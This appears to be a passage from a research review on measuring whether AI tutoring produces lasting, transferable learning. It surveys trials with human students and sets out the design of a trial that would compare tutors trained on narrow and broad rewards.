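Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a test that combines delay with transfer for people who use AI to check whether claims are true. They would practise with the AI, then judge new claims without it 7 to 14 days later. Some claims would resemble those from practice, others would need a different kind of evidence, and others would come from a different subject. The paper presents planned experiments and has no results yet, but the test would suit an AI tutor with little change.

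Trattner would also compare the AI's users with two other groups, one that practises without AI and one that does something unrelated. In his invented example, people later judge 70 percent of claims correctly after practice with AI, 70 percent after practice without it and 60 percent after no practice. The AI then looks more useful than no practice but no better than ordinary practice. A tutor's delayed score needs both comparisons too, because a student who spent the time working through problems alone might have remembered just as much.

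The combined test is harder than either part. If half the students understand the idea after the lesson and half of those can still use it a week later, only a quarter will solve the odd-perimeter problem. When a student fails, the result doesn't show whether they forgot the idea or never understood it. Giving a separate, randomly chosen group of students an odd-perimeter problem right after the lesson would show roughly how many understood the idea to begin with.

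## What tests of human students show about narrow and broad gains

Only tests of human students can show whether people still use what a tutor taught them on a different problem or a week later. Researchers tested students who used tutoring software long before language models could hold a conversation, and found much larger gains on tests that closely matched the lessons than on broad tests.

### Tests that fit the lessons and tests that don't

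*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) combined 50 controlled evaluations of older tutoring programs, which mostly followed rules that experts wrote by hand. The median rise in test scores was 0.66 standard deviations, which would lift an average student to about the 75th percentile. But the gains depended heavily on the test, averaging 0.73 standard deviations on tests written locally to suit the lessons and 0.13 on standardised tests, which publishers or governments write for students everywhere.

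Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education*, found a similar pattern in 645 studies of preschool, reading, mathematics and science programmes. Gains were roughly twice as large on tests the experimenters had made as on independent tests, and roughly twice as large in small trials as in large ones. If small trials use experimenter-made tests more often, trial size accounts for part of the gap between the two kinds of test.

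The close tests may flatter a programme, because students have practised the very kinds of question that come up. Or the broad tests may hardly register a short programme, because most of their questions are about something else. Suppose a standardised test has 40 questions and a programme teaches the topics of seven of them. Scores on both tests have a standard deviation of 20 points. A gain of 0.73 standard deviations on those topics is then 14.6 points, and the gain on the whole standardised test is

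14.6 × 7/40 ≈ 2.6 points, or 0.13 standard deviations

So students who learned a small part of the curriculum could produce the whole gap that Kulik and Fletcher found. Students who learned only routines for the local test could also produce it, if the programme covered more of the standardised test but the routines worked on few of its questions. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs separate results for the seven relevant questions. Students have learned the topics if they improve on those questions as much as on the local test, but if they improve only on the local test, they have just learned to answer questions in its format.

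A standardised test would make a poor reward for a tutor because the dialogue would affect the student's answers to only a few of its questions. A broader reward should vary the form of the problems within the topic the tutor teaches, without adding other topics.

### Success with help and without it

Students who practise with a language model can do well because the software does much of the work. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) measured how well students do when that help stops. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 percent of the mathematics curriculum. Some students practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version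 instructed to give hints and withhold answers, and some without AI. All later took a test without AI.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the students who practised without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48 percent more | 17 percent worse |
| Tutor version | 127 percent more | no better |

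If students without AI had solved 20 practice problems, those with ChatGPT would have solved about 30 and those with the tutor version about 45. A developer who rewarded success during practice would therefore rank the tutor version first, ChatGPT second and no AI last. On the later test, students who had used the tutor version did as well as those who had practiced without AI, and students who had used ChatGPT did worst.

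The test covered the topics the students had just practised, so the poor result with ChatGPT can be explained without a failure of far transfer. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers think these students relied on the software and didn't learn the underlying concepts well enough for the exam. Rogelberg (2026), in *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%*, describes a similar split between homework and exam scores among more than 26,000 Chinese high-school students, though that study concerned AI use in general rather than a tutor.

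The Turkish practice sessions resemble TutorRL's post-dialogue test, where the tutor's help stays visible, while the later exam is closer to EDUARDO's test. The tutor version's result is also a reason for caution about relying on instructions alone. Withholding answers seems to have prevented the harm, but the students learned no more than those who had no AI.

A trial in five British secondary schools shows that even a test taken without help can be too close to the lesson. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial, which followed 165 students aged 13 to 15 for seven weeks on Eedi's mathematics platform. Each short unit on the platform has multiple-choice questions on one topic. When a student got the first question wrong, the platform gave either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was an experienced teacher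 who either wrote the messages alone or supervised LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching.

The researchers randomly assigned students to hints or tutoring, and each tutoring session to a teacher alone or to LearnLM with a teacher. After the hint or chat, the student tried the same question again. The table shows success rates in percent, adjusted for students' earlier performance.

| Test | Hint | Teacher alone | LearnLM with a teacher |
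|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| At least one later attempt in the unit | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

On the repeated question, LearnLM and teachers alone both beat the hint by more than 25 percentage points. On the next topic, the advantage over the hint was 10.1 points for LearnLM (95 percent interval 4.6 to 15.4) and 4.6 points for teachers alone (95 percent interval −0.7 to 9.7).

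Some shrinkage is natural because the next unit covers new material. Even students who had needed no help on the previous unit answered the next unit's first question correctly only 69.0 percent of the time. Students who received hints scored 12.8 points lower. LearnLM closed about four-fifths of that gap, and the teachers alone closed about a third.

The two kinds of tutoring differed by 1.8 points on the repeated question and by 5.5 on the next topic. The interval for the second difference runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so it may not be real. If it is, a reward based on the repeated question would have missed most of it. One possible cause is that LearnLM often kept asking for reasons after a student had found the answer. This can't do much for results on the repeated question, but it might help with the next topic. It also annoyed some students, and the supervising teachers' most common reason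 for changing a message was to adjust the pace, usually so that a student could move on.

The 10.1 points are still modest evidence of transfer. The measure is a single question with four options, so a student who guesses is right a quarter of the time. The researchers counted only next units that students attempted on the same day, so the result can't support conclusions about retention. Each unit also builds on the one before, so its first question tests the next step in a course more than it tests far transfer.

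LearnLM's result also depended on teachers, who checked every message and changed about a quarter of them, although many of the changes were small. If a student cancelled a chat before the first message arrived, the researchers counted the case as a hint. This moves the least patient students from the tutoring group into the hint group, and if those students would have done worse anyway, the advantage over hints is overstated. The comparison between LearnLM and teachers isn't affected, because students couldn't know which they would get. The analysis also uses almost 10,000 answers from only 165 students, so the intervals are too narrow unless it fully allows for the similarity between one student's answers.

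### After a week and after five months

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that students in the Turkish trial may have lost interest once they realised the tutor version wouldn't give them answers. The researchers designed an experiment that gave students more reason to use the help. More than 6,000 middle-school students in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, spent one class period on NUMI, a mathematics platform built for the research. About a week later they took a four-question test in class.

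Three random assignments determined each student's lesson. The first gave half the students an AI tutor that avoided giving answers, while the others saw a worked solution after each mistake. The second required half the students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The third gave half the students one topic to practise and the rest another, so every student's test contained two questions on the topic they had practised and two on the other.

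The three-in-a-row rule has the same weakness as a reward on one follow-up problem, because it makes a short run of success the goal. Among students without the AI tutor, the rule raised the share who had such a run in the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points. It also led students to complete 4.6 more questions in that exercise and spend almost seven more minutes on it. The rule made no detectable difference to their test results a week later. Some students may have guessed or repeated similar questions until they got a run, but we can't tell from the experiment how many did. The extra minutes also left less time for later exercises.

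The AI tutor made students' next answer after a mistake more likely to be correct, which is roughly what Scarlatos and colleagues reward their tutor for. The later benefit was much less certain. Among students who had to follow the three-in-a-row rule, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later on the question that matched the first exercise, but this difference was only marginally significant. For comparison, practising the topic without the AI tutor or the rule raised scores on that question by about 4 points.

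The AI tutor made essentially no difference on the matching question from the unpractised topic. In sixth grade, for example, the topics included dividing fractions and working with percentages, and a good lesson on one may do little for the other, so this result doesn't imply that the tutor drilled its students. The unpractised questions measured what students could do without the lesson. The practised questions were new to the students but generally of the same type as those in the lesson, so the trial tests near transfer after a delay. It doesn't show whether the 3-point gain would remain if the structure of the problem changed.

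*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) also reports that a tutor improved learning on the skills students had practised when it responded to mistakes with questions that guided them back to the correct answer. Explanations, whether generic or personalised, did not reliably beat showing the correct answer. But the students with the tutor spent nearly twice as long practising, which may account for part of their gain.

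The longest of these trials used reinforcement learning to choose practice problems instead of words. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was told not to give answers before a student had made a substantial effort. Half the students worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard, while a program chose the difficulty of each problem for the others.

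The program keeps many guesses about a student's starting level, the highest level the student could reach, and how fast the student learns. After each problem, it revises these guesses using a language model's estimates of how many serious attempts the student made and how productive the conversation with the chatbot was. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems and assigns the first problem from the sequence with the best predicted performance.

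Planning several problems ahead matters because a program rewarded only for success on the next problem would do best by setting the easiest one available. With planning, it can set a hard problem that the student may fail at first, if the model predicts that the effort will improve later results. The goal is still a prediction from a learner model, so the final exam was a real check on it.

Students took that exam on paper at school, without digital devices. Those with personalised sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.28. The gain was 0.215 among beginners and close to zero among students who already knew some Python. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the personalised group was more engaged. Chung and colleagues think this explains most of the difference, but they didn't assign engagement at random, so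 they don't claim to have proved it.

The trial's results leave out 277 of the 1,047 students who took part, including those who dropped out or were flagged for cheating, though losses were similar in both groups. The personalised group also received harder problems on average. Chung and colleagues argue that difficulty alone can't explain the gain, but their evidence comes from a regression on 28 students in an earlier pilot.

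They also say that 0.15 standard deviations is worth six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, assuming that students in strong school systems gain 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year. Given Kulik and Fletcher's results, comparing the gain to general schooling probably makes it look too large, because an exam written for one course picks up that course's effect much better than a general test would.

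Even so, the exam was a demanding test by the standards of this field, because students took it on paper, without the chatbot, at the end of a months-long course. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning with a longer-term goal can help people learn. It doesn't show that a narrow goal would have done worse, because the comparison group had a fixed sequence rather than one trained on a narrow reward.

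### How few studies measure transfer or retention

Trials like these are rare. Adak and colleagues surveyed 88 studies, and only the NUMI experiment meets their strict standard for transfer or delayed retention. Only ten of the 62 studies with an explicit teaching strategy measure human learning. Of the 34 studies that report some result for the learner or the task, ten measure human learning, and the other 24 report only measures such as whether students completed the task or how they behaved in the conversation.

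Studies that train a tutor measure human learning even less often. By the survey's coding, only one of the 15 does, the study by Chung and colleagues. They trained how problems were chosen, but not what the chatbot said. The evidence for the other trained tutors in the survey, including TutorRL, comes only from simulated students, ratings of the teaching or similar measures.

The counts depend on which studies Adak and colleagues included and how they classified them. The Turkish and British trials are not among the 88 studies. They class the Taipei exam as evidence of learning but not of retention, although an exam at the end of a five-month course presumably includes material from its early weeks. A more generous count would find a few more studies, but it wouldn't change the conclusion about tutors trained on a post-dialogue test.

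### A trial that would compare the two rewards

None of these trials compares a tutor trained on a narrow reward with one trained on a broad reward. The closest comparison is in EDUARDO, where Macina and colleagues rewarded one version of the tutor on the tutored problem and another on an unseen variant. Nobody has reported testing these two versions with human students. A tutor can also earn both rewards by drilling a routine.

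A decisive trial would train two copies of the same language model with different rewards, keeping the tutored problems, the simulated student, the number of dialogues and the rules against giving away the solution the same. One reward would use test problems that differ from the tutored problem only in their numbers. The other would mix those with problems that have a different structure or require the student to choose a method.

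The developer should repeat the training with each reward several times. Suppose students' results have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs with the same reward. With one run per reward, the difference between the rewards has a standard error of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, however many students take part. With eight runs per reward, the standard error falls to 1.5 points. A typical EDUARDO run takes less than a day, so the repeats are one of the less demanding parts of the trial.

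Students would then work with a randomly chosen tutor for a fixed time, without knowing how the developer had trained it. The time is fixed because a tutor that keeps students longer could help them just by giving them more practice. Another group should spend the same time on the problems without a tutor. The trial also needs a setting where students talk to the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied Khanmigo in schools for two years and found gains similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI. The median student messaged Khanmigo in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Unlike a simulated student, who reads every word, real students may ignore both tutors, in which case the two rewards will look equally good.

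The test would contain near-transfer items and audit items of types that neither reward used. Someone outside the project should write the audit items. Half the students would take the test straight after the session, and the other half a week later.

Suppose the audit part has eight items, students solve about half of them, and answers by the same student have a correlation of 0.2. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, the trial needs results from about 470 students for each reward at each date. If a fifth of those assigned to the later test don't take it, the researchers have to recruit about 2,100 students for the two rewards, plus the students who practise alone. Differences between training runs would raise the number. But the NUMI experiment involved more than 6,000 students and took two class periods, so a trial of this size is feasible.

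The important comparison is between the two tutors on each type of item. The table gives four possible results, with differences calculated as the score with the broadly trained tutor minus the score with the narrowly trained one.

| Near-transfer items | Audit items | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| −5 points | +5 points | The narrow reward led to drill |
| 0 | +5 points | The broad reward improved transfer at no cost to near problems |
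| −5 points | −5 points | The broad reward was too hard to learn from and produced a worse tutor |
| 0 | 0 | The rewards made no difference, or students used the tutors too little |

Transcripts would help with the last row, since they show how much students wrote and whether the two tutors taught differently. The test a week later could also change the answer. If the broadly trained tutor is ahead on audit items right after the session but not a week later, varied test problems alone are not enough. An immediate audit would also miss any benefit that appears only after a week.
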